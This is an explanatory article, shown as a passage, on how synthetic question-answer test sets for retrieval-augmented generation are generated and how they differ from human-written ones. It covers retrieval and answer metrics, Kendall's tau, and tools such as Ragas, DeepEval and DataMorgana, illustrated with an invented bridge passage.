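# Synthetic question-answer test sets for retrieval-augmented generation, and how they differ from human ones

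## How RAG systems are tested, and where test questions come from

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which software fetches relevant passages from a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Companies use it for customer service, sales and human resources because a language model alone has two gaps, described in *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023): it cannot answer questions about events after its training, and it is unreliable on facts that appear only rarely in its training text. Private company documents are an extreme case because they were never in the training text.

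To test a RAG system, its builders need questions with known answers. Many builders have none, so they use a language model to write questions and answers from the system's documents. These synthetic questions are cheap to produce in large numbers. How closely a team's conclusions match those it would have drawn from human questions depends on what the test measures and which people the human questions come from.

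### From a question to an answer

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) includes a question that someone at the software company Pegasystems asked an internal sales assistant: "Can Pega GenAI coach be used on a mobile device?" The paper's baseline RAG system handles it in a fairly typical way.

Before any question arrives, software cuts each document into chunks of 1,000 words. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 200 words, so a passage split by one cut usually appears whole in the neighbouring chunk. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes in, the retriever (the part of the system that finds passages) embeds it in the same way and ranks the chunks by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings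 treated as directions in space. It keeps at most five chunks that clear a minimum similarity and pastes them into a prompt. The answering model, here GPT-4o-mini, answers from that prompt, or declines if the chunks do not support an answer.

Other retrievers match words. The standard formula, BM25, ranks a chunk higher the more of the question's words it contains, gives rare words more weight, and penalizes long chunks. For the question above, "GenAI" and "coach" would contribute most to the score. Search by embeddings can find a chunk about "the phone app" that never contains the words "mobile device", though it can also return a chunk about some other feature on mobile. Hybrid search combines the two. In *Know Your RAG*, Teixeira de Lima, Gupta and colleagues (2024) use a version with a text weight that runs from 0 (embeddings only) to 1 (word matching only). They found that the best weight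 can change with the kind of question, even over one collection of documents.

The developer of a RAG system chooses its chunk size, retriever, number of retrieved chunks, prompt and answering model, and each combination is in effect a different system. Developers test mostly to choose among these combinations.

### Why organisations seldom have a test set

A full test set pairs each question with a reference answer and the passage that contains the answer. Evaluators use the passage to score the retriever and the reference answer to score the final reply.

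Many public test sets of this form exist, but a team running an assistant over, say, sensor data sheets learns little from questions about Wikipedia articles. Van Elburg and colleagues also point out that the answering model has probably trained on Wikipedia, so it may do well without using the retrieved chunks.

Building a local test set is expensive. According to *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023), practitioners traditionally need people to annotate test questions, the passages to retrieve and the responses for their own subject area. The alternative is to run candidate systems in production and collect users' preferences, which requires users as well as expertise and money. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), who tested a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology, note in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* that no usage logs exist before deployment and that operators of published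 systems rarely release logs linking each question to its source page. Even at Pegasystems, which already had assistants in use, van Elburg and colleagues ended up with only 94 validated question-answer pairs for one product and 99 for another.

### Scoring one system

Two measures score the retriever alone. Hit@k is the share of questions for which a correct source appears among the first k results, so if the right page comes third, the question is a hit for Hit@5 but a miss for Hit@1. Recall@k is the share of a question's relevant passages that appear among the first k results. If two passages are relevant and one of them is in the top five, Recall@5 is 0.5. When each question has one correct passage, as in the experiments of Teixeira de Lima and colleagues, the two measures give the same number.

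Scoring the written answer is harder. The oldest approach counts words shared with the reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words, the reference answer m words and the system's answer n words, then

recall = L / m

precision = L / n

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n)

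*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a large public set of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, includes the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", with the reference answer "gravity". If a system answers "Precipitation falls because of gravity", recall is 1, precision is one word in five, and F1 is 0.33, although the answer is right. BLEU, a related measure, is based on the share of the answer's words and short phrases that also occur in the reference. Levenshtein similarity is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other.

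Semantic similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the reference, so it doesn't depend on matching words. "It works on phones" and "Yes, the mobile application has that feature" have no words in common, but they should still score well above two unrelated sentences.

The remaining scores come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers or retrieved passages. Three of them recur in the research on synthetic test sets:

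- Faithfulness is the share of the answer that the retrieved chunks support. The judge splits the answer into separate statements and checks each against the chunks. Three supported statements out of four give 0.75.
- Answer relevance measures whether the reply addresses the question. The judge sees only the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering; the score is the average cosine similarity between those and the real question. A reply about the price of GenAI Coach would lead back to questions about price, and so score lower on the mobile question.
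- Context precision measures whether the useful chunks sit near the top of the results. At each rank that holds a relevant chunk, one takes the share of relevant chunks up to that point, and then averages those shares. In the documentation page Ragas' *Context Precision*, the question is where the Eiffel Tower stands and the retriever returns one chunk on the tower and one on the Brandenburg Gate. The score is 1.0 with the tower first and 0.5 with it second.

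None of these three metrics measures whether an answer is true. If the retriever returns an outdated manual, the answer can be fully faithful to it and still be wrong. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) also distinguishes faithfulness from correctness. Answer relevance ignores factual accuracy by design.

Es and colleagues tested how well the judges agree with people. They took 50 Wikipedia pages, produced a better and a worse answer for each, and asked two annotators to pick the better one. The faithfulness score agreed with the annotators in 95% of cases and the answer relevance score in 78%. The judge was a 2023 model, and today's would probably do better. The test is also limited because ChatGPT wrote all the questions, so this evidence for the judges comes from synthetic questions too.

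### Comparing two rankings

A team that is choosing a system cares about the order of the candidates. The usual measure of how well two test sets agree on that order is Kendall's tau (τ). Take every possible pair of systems. A pair is concordant if both test sets put the same system ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. With P concordant pairs, Q discordant pairs and n systems,

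τ = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

where the bottom line is simply the number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones come out around 0. Say that human questions rank four systems A, B, C, D and synthetic questions rank them B, A, C, D. There are six pairs, and the two sets disagree only about A and B, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

Researchers often treat a correlation of 0.9 between two rankings of systems as the pass mark, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues do when they rank RAG systems. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), a report on a search-engine evaluation exercise, traces this number to a study from 2000 in which the information-retrieval researcher Ellen Voorhees had different people judge which documents were relevant. The resulting rankings of search systems correlated at between 0.841 and 0.996, with an average of 0.938. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian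 Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) still uses this pass mark. It reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 between rankings from model-made and reference relevance judgements, and treats the rankings as equivalent on that basis.

There are two reasons to be careful about applying this threshold to synthetic test sets. First, both of those studies kept the same questions and changed only the relevance judgements, whereas a synthetic test set replaces the questions and usually the reference answers as well. Second, when few systems are compared, τ falls below the threshold if just two neighbouring systems swap places. One such swap lowers τ to 0.67 with four systems and 0.8 with five, and it takes at least seven systems for τ to stay above the threshold (19/21, or 0.905). Van Elburg and colleagues compare four retrieval set-ups and five answering models, and they run no significance tests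 because the numbers are so small. In comparisons of that size, a τ of 0.67 may only mean that two nearly identical systems swapped places.

τ also gives every pair the same weight. Swapping the top two of four systems and swapping the bottom two both give 0.67, but only the swap at the top changes which system a team would pick. Ties add some further noise, since researchers handle them differently: Saad-Falcon and colleagues count a tied pair as discordant, while *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) leaves tied pairs out of the calculation. It seems worth looking at the underlying scores whenever someone quotes a τ for a handful of systems.

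### Whose questions count as human

Studies of synthetic test sets usually treat a human test set as the standard, but the people who wrote the questions in those human sets worked under very different conditions.

For SQuAD, a crowdworker saw one Wikipedia paragraph and had about four minutes to write up to five questions on it, highlighting the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The instructions encouraged workers to use their own words, and the interface disabled copy and paste. Still, workers wrote questions whose answers they could already see and did not need, which is close to what a language model does when it writes a question from a passage. The dataset has 107,785 questions, and every answer is a span of the source text.

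*Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, instead uses anonymised queries that people typed into Google before anyone had chosen a passage, so nobody shaped the questions to fit the answers. An annotator received each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results, and marked a long answer (typically a paragraph) and a short one where the page had them. The selection is still not neutral, because it excludes queries with no Wikipedia page near the top of their results. Earlier sets such as WikiQA and TREC-QA also draw on search logs, although a human editor worked on the TREC-QA questions as well.

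Test questions can come from the logs of a deployed assistant, as in the Pegasystems sets. For the product Launchpad, a domain expert kept only the relevant and sensible user queries, which presumably removed much of what users really type. The reference answers in this "human benchmark" are the assistant's own replies, checked and edited by the expert.

When a system has no users yet, a survey is the best substitute for live questions. Kucia and Gawlik asked enrolled students for questions they had recently needed answered, and 89 students supplied 322, many as short as "Session end date?". The needs were real, but Kucia and Gawlik suspect that survey fatigue made the questions shorter than live ones would be. They caution that the set may not fully represent live traffic.

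A human benchmark can therefore differ from real use in its own ways. If a synthetic set and SQuAD rank systems differently, part of the cause may be that the two sets test different tasks, such as writing a full sentence and copying a phrase. The disagreement alone does not show which set is closer to what users will ask. Evidence from a system's own users deserves more weight on that question, even when the samples are small.

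### Right scores and right rankings

One could want a synthetic test set to give systems the same scores that people's questions would, or to rank the systems in the same order. A test set can meet one of these goals without meeting the other.

Suppose two retrievers have Hit@5 of 0.90 and 0.85 on synthetic questions, but 0.55 and 0.50 on users' questions. The synthetic scores are both 35 points too high, but they rank the retrievers correctly, so τ is 1. If the scores on users' questions were instead 0.86 and 0.88, both synthetic scores would be within four points of them, but a team relying on the synthetic scores would choose the worse retriever.

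A test set that ranks systems correctly is enough for comparing chunk sizes, but deciding whether a benefits assistant is good enough for claimants to use requires an accurate score, since every system in the ranking could be inadequate. A large gap between synthetic and human scores is not by itself evidence of a bad ranking. The ranking changes when the gap differs enough from one system to the next, for instance because the wording of synthetic questions helps word matching more than embedding search.

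## How language models write test questions and reference answers

The wording of a synthetic question depends on the material and instructions given to the model that writes it. Most methods follow the same basic steps, which Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025) call "generate then filter" in *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*. Software picks documents from the collection, a language model writes questions answerable from each document and then writes the answers, and a last step removes bad pairs. The methods differ mainly in what happens before the model writes its question.

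One passage, put through each method in turn, makes the differences easier to see. The passage is an invention, as are all the questions and answers about it below, which show what each method's instructions would plausibly lead to:

> The Harrow Bridge, opened to traffic in March 1932, replaced a ferry and cut the crossing from forty minutes to two.

### One prompt per document

The simplest method skips any analysis of the documents. LlamaIndex's *Building Evaluation from Scratch*, a tutorial for an open-source RAG library, applies it to the research paper on Meta's Llama 2 models. The code splits the paper into chunks of about 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) and sends them to GPT-4 one at a time. The prompt instructs the model to act as a teacher and write ten varied quiz questions using only the supplied text. A second prompt gives the model the same chunk and one of the questions,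 with instructions to answer from the chunk alone.

On the Harrow passage this would give quiz questions such as "What did the Harrow Bridge replace?", with the answer "The Harrow Bridge replaced a ferry." One sentence doesn't contain ten facts, so the later questions would probably be about the text itself, such as "What is the main topic of the passage?" The tutorial's sample output has several of this kind, including one that asks for the document's source and its page count. GPT-4's reference answer gives the source as "1" and the length as 77 pages. GPT-4 could answer because the code passes it the file's metadata along with the text. A user would be unlikely to ask this, since users don't know which document the retriever will find.

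The developer sets the quiz style here but lets the model choose the length of the answer. GPT-4 mostly repeats the question in a full sentence, so when a question asks for the name of the fine-tuned models, the reference answer is sixteen words long, though "Llama 2-Chat" would be enough. A team that only wants to test its retriever can skip the answers. LlamaIndex's *Usage Pattern (Retrieval)* describes a function that pairs each question with its source chunk, which is the only reference data needed to compute Hit@k.

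Roucher's *RAG Evaluation*, a notebook from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, uses a stricter prompt. The code cuts the company's documentation into 2,000-character chunks, draws some at random and sends each one to the open model Mixtral-8x7B. Roucher instructs the model to write a single factoid question, meaning one that a short, specific fact can answer, together with the answer. The question must be phrased like a search-engine query and must not contain phrases such as "according to the passage". The code then drops any answer of 300 characters or more. For the Harrow passage, one would expect the question "When did the Harrow Bridge open to traffic?" and the answer "March 1932".

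With this method, whoever writes the prompt controls style and answer length, but the questions are less varied. When Teixeira de Lima and colleagues ran almost the same prompt with another model, 95% of the questions asked for a single fact.

In both recipes, the question-writing model receives only one chunk of the collection, so it cannot check whether a question like "When did the bridge open?" also matches other passages.

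### Filtering by search and by rating

The round-trip filter deals with that problem. According to Filice and colleagues, an early system called InPars scored each question for similarity to its document and kept the best pairs, and another, Promptagator, replaced the score with an actual search, as ARES later did too. The procedure has three steps:

1. The question-writing model writes a question from a passage.
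2. Software submits the question as a query to a retriever that searches the whole collection.
3. The pair stays in the test set only if the original passage comes out on top.

Suppose the collection covers several dozen bridges. The question "How long did the crossing take before the bridge opened?" would probably retrieve a passage about a different bridge first, so the filter would drop it. The filter would keep "How long did the crossing take before the Harrow Bridge opened?" Dropping the first question makes sense, because a system that returned a passage about a different bridge would lose points for a reasonable reading of the question.

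The drawback is that the filter in step 2 favours whichever retriever it uses. If that is BM25, then BM25 ranks the right passage first for every surviving question, so its Hit@1 on the finished test set is 1.0 and embedding search can at best tie. Filtering with a retriever that isn't being compared would reduce this bias, though it would presumably still favour candidates that work in a similar way. The filter also removes questions whose passages are hard to find for any reason, including good questions that a better retriever would have handled.

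Other filters rely on ratings by a language model. In Roucher's notebook, Mixtral rates each question from 1 to 5 on three points, and must write out its reasons before it gives the number:

- groundedness, or whether the chunk clearly answers the question
- relevance, or whether the question would be useful to the intended users
- standing alone, or whether someone could understand the question without the chunk

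A question must score at least 4 on all three criteria. Roucher expects about half to fail and so advises a team that wants 100 questions to generate more than 200.

The relevance prompt describes the users as developers who build language applications with Hugging Face's tools, so any other team has to rewrite that line. Roucher's example of an irrelevant question is "What is the date when transformers 4.29.1 was released?" A question about the month the Harrow Bridge opened might get a 5 if the prompt describes the users as local historians and a 2 if it describes them as drivers. Either way, the rating is one model's guess about people whose questions the team has never seen.

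The ratings also favour specific questions that use the documents' own jargon. The stand-alone prompt can give full marks to a question full of obscure technical nouns and acronyms, as long as someone with the documentation would understand them. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues, who adapted Roucher's prompts, also rate how well the wording would lead a search to the passage, and give low marks to general questions even when the passage answers them. "Session end date?", a real question that Kucia and Gawlik collected from students in Warsaw, would probably score badly on that scale.

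### Rewriting simple questions into harder ones

Single-fact questions are easy, so a developer who wants harder ones can have the model rewrite its first attempt. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues trace the idea to Evol-Instruct, a technique for producing complex questions from simple "seed" questions. One of its instructions adds a constraint, turning a question about the boiling point of water into one about its boiling point at a pressure of 5 atmospheres. Older versions of the evaluation library Ragas rewrote questions about documents in the same way.

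DeepEval, another open-source library, still works this way. According to its guide *Generate Synthetic Test Data for LLM Applications*, the software cuts documents into chunks and has a model score sampled chunks for clarity, depth, structure and relevance. It then builds a "context" from a chunk and others whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to it. A model writes questions from this small group of related chunks. DeepEval's default settings allow up to three contexts per document and up to two questions per context.

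The rest of the pipeline, as DeepEval's *Golden Synthesizer* lays it out, runs in this order: write a question, filter it, rewrite it, and adjust the style. The rewriting step picks at random from seven instructions, such as requiring several steps of reasoning, adding a condition, or posing a hypothetical. If the seed question is "What did the Harrow Bridge replace?", three of the seven might go like this:

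- Comparative: "How much faster was the crossing by the Harrow Bridge than by the ferry it replaced?" The answer is 38 minutes, and the passage supports it.
- Hypothetical: "If the Harrow Bridge had closed for repairs in 1933, how much longer would the crossing have taken?" A model would likely answer 38 minutes again, but that assumes the ferry was still running.
- In-breadth, which widens the topic: "How did new bridges change local travel in the 1930s?" The passage barely touches this.

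The last two have drifted away from their source. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues call this the main weakness of rewriting, since the model may invent something each time it is called. Ragas used to check the question after each rewrite, which reduced drift but made the process expensive. According to its documentation, DeepEval filters before rewriting, so it doesn't rate the final wording.

The filter can also let through questions that fail it, as DeepEval's developers warn. A model scores each question from 0 to 1 for clarity and for making sense without further context. If the score is below 0.5, the software tries again up to three times, then uses the best attempt even if that also failed. When Filice and colleagues ran DeepEval on papers about coronaviruses, one of the resulting questions was how Australian–Japanese biomedical research would differ today if two conferences had never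 taken place, which probably no document could answer.

Developers can describe the application's purpose and setting, and the formats they want for questions and reference answers. These fields are empty by default, which leaves the choices to the model.

The software company Red Hat (2026) uses rewriting for a different purpose. Its pipeline takes topics from a document, writes questions about them, and refines those into what the company calls "realistic, user-style queries". It then writes answers from the source, removes pairs that the source doesn't support, and extracts the shortest passage that contains each answer. Writing the answers after the questions are refined, and then filtering the pairs, should catch some of the drift. The pipeline uses no real queries, so how much its questions sound like those of users depends on the model.

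### Linking the documents before writing

The Ragas library, as described in *Testset Generation for RAG*, now starts by building a knowledge graph, in which the nodes are pieces of text and related pieces are linked. It first splits documents into nodes, such as one for each section of a financial report. Extractors, which may be language models or fixed rules, then attach information to each node, such as the names and key phrases it contains. A relationship builder links nodes that share this information. In the documentation's example, two short texts on relativity are linked because both mention Einstein. In a Ragas tutorial, ten documents produce a graph with 48 nodes and 605 links.

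Ragas uses the graph to find passages that belong in the same question. It classifies questions by whether they need one source (single-hop) or two or more (multi-hop), and by whether they are about facts (specific) or call for interpretation (abstract). By default, half of the test set is single-hop and specific, a quarter is multi-hop and specific, and a quarter is multi-hop and abstract.

A multi-hop question about the Harrow passage needs a second document from the collection. Suppose that document, also invented, reads "The Harrow ferry made its first crossing in 1871." Both texts mention the ferry, so the builder could link them. The model could then write "How many years did the Harrow ferry run before a bridge replaced it?", with the answer 61. An abstract question over the same pair might be "How did travel at Harrow change between the 1870s and the 1930s?" If the second document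 used the name "the Tilbrook boat" instead, the builder might well miss the connection, and the model would not write a question combining the two.

Ragas generates each question from a "scenario" that consists of the chosen nodes, a length (short, medium or long) and a style such as web search or chat. Its documentation lists a persona, such as a senior or junior engineer, as a planned feature, though Filice and colleagues already describe it as part of Ragas. None of these settings fixes the length of the reference answer. Teams that want only single-hop questions can use a graph without links, as in another Ragas tutorial.

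### Writing the answer before the question

All the recipes so far write a question and then look for its answer. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues, at IBM Research, reverse the order:

1. The model reduces the passage to a theme of a few words.
2. It extracts up to five factual statements, each of which must make sense without any other source.
3. For harder questions it either merges these into three summary statements or draws three conclusions that the passage implies but doesn't state.
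4. Software picks one statement at random, and the model writes a question that only this statement answers, using the theme to avoid a generic wording.

With the theme "opening of the Harrow Bridge", the results might be:

| Type | Statement, which becomes the reference answer | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in March 1932. | When did the Harrow Bridge open? |
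| Summary | The Harrow Bridge replaced a ferry in 1932 and shortened the crossing by 38 minutes. | What changed when the Harrow Bridge opened? |
| Reasoning | The Harrow Bridge made it practical to cross for work every day. | How did the Harrow Bridge affect commuting? |

In step 4, the model sees the theme and one statement but no longer the passage, which leaves it little room to ask about anything else. The prompt asks for a concise question in search-engine style. The statement itself is the reference answer, so the answer is always at least one full sentence, even where "March 1932" would do.

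Without the theme, the researchers got questions like "What's the city's population?", which suit a reader who already has the article on Paris open. With it, they got "What is the population of Paris?", which suits someone searching all of Wikipedia. The second kind is the sensible choice for a large collection, but it also puts the name of the right article in the question.

Developers don't always get the type of question they request. The researchers used the same model, Llama-3-70b, to write the questions and then label them by type, and its labels often differed from the types requested. They attribute this partly to the model's tendency to choose the single-fact label and partly to some passages being too short or too factual to support a summary or a conclusion. A one-sentence passage like the Harrow one is a borderline case.

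Since each question takes three or four model calls, Teixeira de Lima and colleagues also trained a small model, Flan-T5-large, on pairs that the full procedure had produced. The small model generates 2,000 questions with answers in about 15 minutes on a laptop chip. It writes the question before the answer, reversing the original order, so more of its questions have no answer in the passage. The researchers still recommend it because they consider it cheaper to generate many questions and discard the bad ones.

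### Drawing question types and users from a configuration file

DataMorgana, the tool by Filice and colleagues, comes closest to giving a team control over who seems to be asking. The team writes a configuration file that describes, in ordinary language, the kinds of questions and users it expects, and can give each kind a probability. The general-purpose version sorts questions in four ways:

- factoid or open-ended
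- with or without a premise, in which users mention something about themselves
- one of four phrasings, from a short keyword search to a long natural question
- close to the document's wording or far from it

That makes 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, not counting user types. A hospital might add four user types (patients, doctors, researchers and health authorities), which would bring the total to 128.

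For each question, the software draws one category from every group, picks a document, and inserts the team's descriptions word for word into a prompt. The prompt gives the model the role of a "user simulator" and states that real users cannot access the documents, so the questions must never mention the documents or their authors. The model returns three candidate pairs. A filter then checks that each question makes sense by itself and fits the drawn categories, and that the answer is faithful to the document. If several pairs pass, the software picks one at random.

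Two draws for the Harrow passage could turn out like this:

| Categories drawn | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Novice; factoid; no premise; short search query; far from the document | Harrow boat service ended when | March 1932 |
| Novice; open-ended; with premise; long and natural; close to the document | I'm reading up on local history. What difference did the Harrow Bridge make once it opened to traffic? | It replaced a ferry and cut the crossing from forty minutes to two. |

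The first of these looks far more like something a person would type than the questions the earlier recipes would produce. Some of the combinations drawn make little sense, however. The software can combine "with premise" with "short search query", which leaves at most six words for both a personal remark and a question. Filice and colleagues don't enforce consistency and leave the model or the filter to resolve such conflicts.

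The tool also suits controlled experiments, because the team using it defines the categories. In *LTRR*, Kim and Diaz (2026) defined five question types and two kinds of user, expert and novice, to train software that sends each question to the best of several retrievers. They could then leave one question type out of training to see how the software handled it.

The largest published example is *LiveRAG* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025), a set of 895 questions from a RAG competition. Its configuration has eight groups of categories, including politeness, spelling mistakes (none, mild or severe) and the user's role. These allow 8,064 combinations, so the 895 questions can cover at most one in nine. Answer length now has its own group, in which a third of the options make the question ask for a short answer, a third make it ask for a detailed one, and the rest leave the length open.

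The documents for this set came from a corpus of ordinary web pages, many of them unsuitable for writing questions. The researchers therefore had a model list topics and subtopics, searched the corpus for each subtopic, and had the model score the pages they found for factual content, interest, credibility, offensiveness, sexual content and freshness. The question-writing step used only the pages that passed.

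Two question types, comparisons and questions on two aspects of one subject, need a second document. The procedure for finding it goes as follows:

1. The model reads the first document and writes three questions that it can answer only in part, each with a search query for the missing part.
2. Software runs the three queries and retrieves five documents for each.
3. The model picks the document that best complements the first, or none if nothing fits. Neither document may contain the information that the question takes from the other.
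4. The model sees both documents and writes the question and the answer.

For the Harrow passage, a search for "Harrow ferry history" might find the invented sentence about 1871, and the resulting question might be "When did the Harrow ferry start running, and what replaced it?" This step resembles the round-trip filter because the second document is always one that a search engine has found. In the finished set, 137 of the 895 questions are based on two documents.

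Carmel and colleagues acknowledge that each reference answer comes from one or two documents, so a good reply can count as wrong if other documents in the corpus give a better answer or contradict the reference. They removed problem cases by hand. They also describe the questions as projections of what users might need, and advise caution in applying results from the test set to real use.

### What a document-first method leaves out

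Every recipe above starts from a passage that contains the answer, which makes some kinds of question hard or impossible to get.

The clearest gap is the lack of questions that the documents don't answer. "How much was the toll on the Harrow Bridge?" is a natural question, but the passage doesn't give the toll. Most of the filters described above exist to remove such questions. Keeping them on purpose is also difficult, because someone would have to check that no other document in the collection gives the toll. Filice and colleagues dropped unanswerable questions from a comparison because it is too hard to guarantee that no document in a large collection holds the answer. If every test question has an answer, a system that declines to answer is always wrong, and a system that makes up answers when it finds nothing is never penalized for doing so on unanswerable questions, where it does the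 most damage.

The second gap is questions from people who don't know the documents' vocabulary. A model that writes questions from a passage containing "Harrow Bridge" and "ferry" will use those words unless told otherwise. DataMorgana tells the model to use different words, and "boat service" is a real improvement on "ferry", but the model is still paraphrasing a text it understands. A local who has always called the bridge "the Toll" would search for that name, and no instruction will make the model produce a nickname that appears in neither the passage nor its training data. Nor will the model reproduce the question of someone who half-remembers the story and asks about a tunnel. SQuAD shares much of this weakness because its crowdworkers also wrote questions with the paragraph in view.

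DeepEval, LlamaIndex and DataMorgana spread questions over documents, whereas people's questions cluster around a few topics. If a company has 500 documents, a third of all staff questions might concern the one on parental leave. DeepEval's default limits allow at most six questions per document, so parental leave would get six out of a possible 3,000, or 0.2%. The LlamaIndex recipe writes ten questions for every chunk, so longer documents get more questions, whatever people want to know. DataMorgana's probabilities apply to kinds of question and user, and it samples the documents separately. A team could weight the documents by hand in any of these tools, but it would need to know what people ask about, and teams usually turn to synthetic questions because they don't know this.

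## How question and answer form can change scores and rankings

A synthetic question can be clear and have a correct reference answer, and still be a poor substitute for what people ask, because it sets a different task. Van Elburg and colleagues call this task mismatch, and suggest it as one reason why some of their synthetic and human test sets ranked the same systems differently. It has three parts:

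- question style: whether the question is a keyword search, a full sentence or a chatty message, and whether it has typos
- specificity: how narrowly the wording identifies the passage with the answer
- answer form: whether the reference answer is a few words copied from the source (extractive) or a newly written sentence or paragraph (abstractive)

The worked examples below use the invented Harrow Bridge passage and invented counts. They show how each part of the mismatch can change scores, but not how often this happens.

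### Two correct answers, two references

Suppose the question is when the Harrow Bridge opened. System A replies "1932" and system B replies "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932". Both are right. A team scores them with ROUGE-L F1, which is 2L / (m + n), where L is the number of shared words, m is the number of words in the reference and n is the number of words in the answer.

If a crowdworker wrote the reference under SQuAD's rules, it is "1932", so m = 1 and L = 1 for both systems. A scores 2 / (1 + 1) = 1.00 and B scores 2 / (1 + 7) = 0.25.

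A reference written by a language model is more likely to be a sentence, such as "The bridge was opened to traffic in March 1932", which has nine words (m = 9). A then scores 2 / (9 + 1) = 0.20. B scores 14 / (9 + 7) = 0.875 because all seven of its words occur in the reference in the same order.

System A leads by 0.75 with the first reference and trails by 0.675 with the second, even though neither answer changed. A team relying on this score would pick whichever system writes answers about as long as the references.

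Other word-based metrics behave differently. Exact match requires the answer to be identical to the reference, while containment requires it to include the whole reference. Word recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.

| Measure | A, reference "1932" | B, reference "1932" | A, full-sentence reference | B, full-sentence reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
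| Containment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Word recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.875 |

Containment and word recall ignore extra words, so they don't penalize a long answer when the reference is short, but they don't help a short answer when the reference is long. ROUGE-L can also be computed using only recall. In *ROUGE*, Lin gives a formula with an adjustable weight on recall and notes that an early series of summarization evaluations set the weight so high that only recall mattered. With that setting, A and B would tie on the short reference, but A would still lose badly on the long one.

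Long reference answers can make some measures useless. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) tests a system for a scientific facility against paragraph-length reference answers, so exact match is nearly always zero. The researchers had a model extract a short answer from each paragraph and treated containment as the appropriate measure.

Scores for real systems are also sensitive to answer length. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports word-level F1 for GPT-4o-mini on questions about long conversations. Changing only the answering instructions produced scores of 18.7, 36.1 and 52.9, with the highest coming from a prompt for terse answers.

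Answer length can also depend on the retriever's settings. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave models one to five documents that each supported the answer and asked for the shortest correct answer. The answers still got longer as the number of documents grew, and exact match and F1 gradually fell. Word recall held steady, and both word recall and an LLM judge's scores rose when the added documents came from different genres. A team that used F1 and short references to test how many chunks to retrieve could therefore conclude that more documents hurt even though they helped.

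Scoring the same answers to the same questions, against the same references, with a different metric can change a ranking. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, scored eight models on questions with short reference answers. On the dataset Quoref, Gemma 2 9B beat Qwen 2 72B on F1 by 68.8 to 62.3, but the researchers' preferred LLM judge scored Qwen higher, by 87.1 to 78.1. That judge was a Qwen model, but judges from two other model families also scored Qwen's answers higher. Mixtral 8x7B came seventh of eight on F1 and third with the preferred judge. Across all eight models, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.57.

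The form of an answer affects an LLM judge less because the judge compares meaning. A and B give the same fact, so a judge should accept both, or reject both if it requires the month given in the longer reference. Ho and colleagues compared their measures with human judgements of 1,288 answers and found a correlation of 0.85 for the best judge, 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar gap on 200 answers, with agreement of 0.723 for a judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. It used a ROUGE-L pass mark of 0.3, so B's 0.25 would count as an error. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two measures disagreed, so the gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary answers.

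*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a tendency among LLM judges to prefer wordier responses even when the extra words add no information. This bias presumably has less effect when a judge checks an answer against a reference than when it rates an essay, but some remains. In one example from Ho and colleagues, the question was which profession two men shared, and the reference was "actor". The judge accepted an answer that listed five professions, but the human annotator rejected it.

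*The Illusion of Progress* also tested BERTScore, which compares texts through the embeddings of their words, and found it worse than ROUGE at separating right answers from wrong ones. Semantic similarity compares embeddings of whole answers, but a bare year and a nine-word sentence are still quite different texts, so the short answer would probably lose some points.

Faithfulness and answer relevance need no reference answer, so the form of the reference cannot affect either score. Answer relevance does depend on the form of the system's reply, because the judge has to guess the question from it, and "1932" could answer thousands of questions. Hit@k scores only the retriever, so answer form does not affect it.

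Differences in answer length seem to explain part of the disagreement between ROUGE-L's model rankings and people's. When *L-Eval* (2023) told models how many words the reference answer had, the rank correlation (τ) between the two rankings rose from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Rare words and vague questions

Question style and specificity act earlier, when the retriever searches for the passage. A common version of BM25 gives each word the weight

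ln(1 + (N − d + 0.5) / (d + 0.5))

where N is the number of passages in the collection and d the number that contain the word. Suppose that a collection has 1,000 passages, of which 3 contain "Harrow", 40 contain "traffic" and 60 contain "bridge". The weights are then 5.7, 3.2 and 2.8. The full formula also adjusts for repeated words and passage length, which this example ignores.

A model given the Harrow passage might write "When did the Harrow Bridge open to traffic?" The passage shares all three words with the question, so BM25 finds it easily, scoring it 11.7 against 6.0 for a passage about traffic on another bridge. Embedding search should do well too, but passages about other bridges opening have nearly the same meaning, and the name is only a small part of what the embedding represents.

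Someone who half-remembers the story might ask "When did they stop the old boat?" The question shares only the word "the" with the passage, and BM25 gives that word almost no weight, so it ranks every passage containing "boat" or "old" above the right one. Embedding search might find the right passage, because "boat" and "ferry" are close in meaning, but it will also find passages about other ferries, and the question doesn't identify which one the person means.

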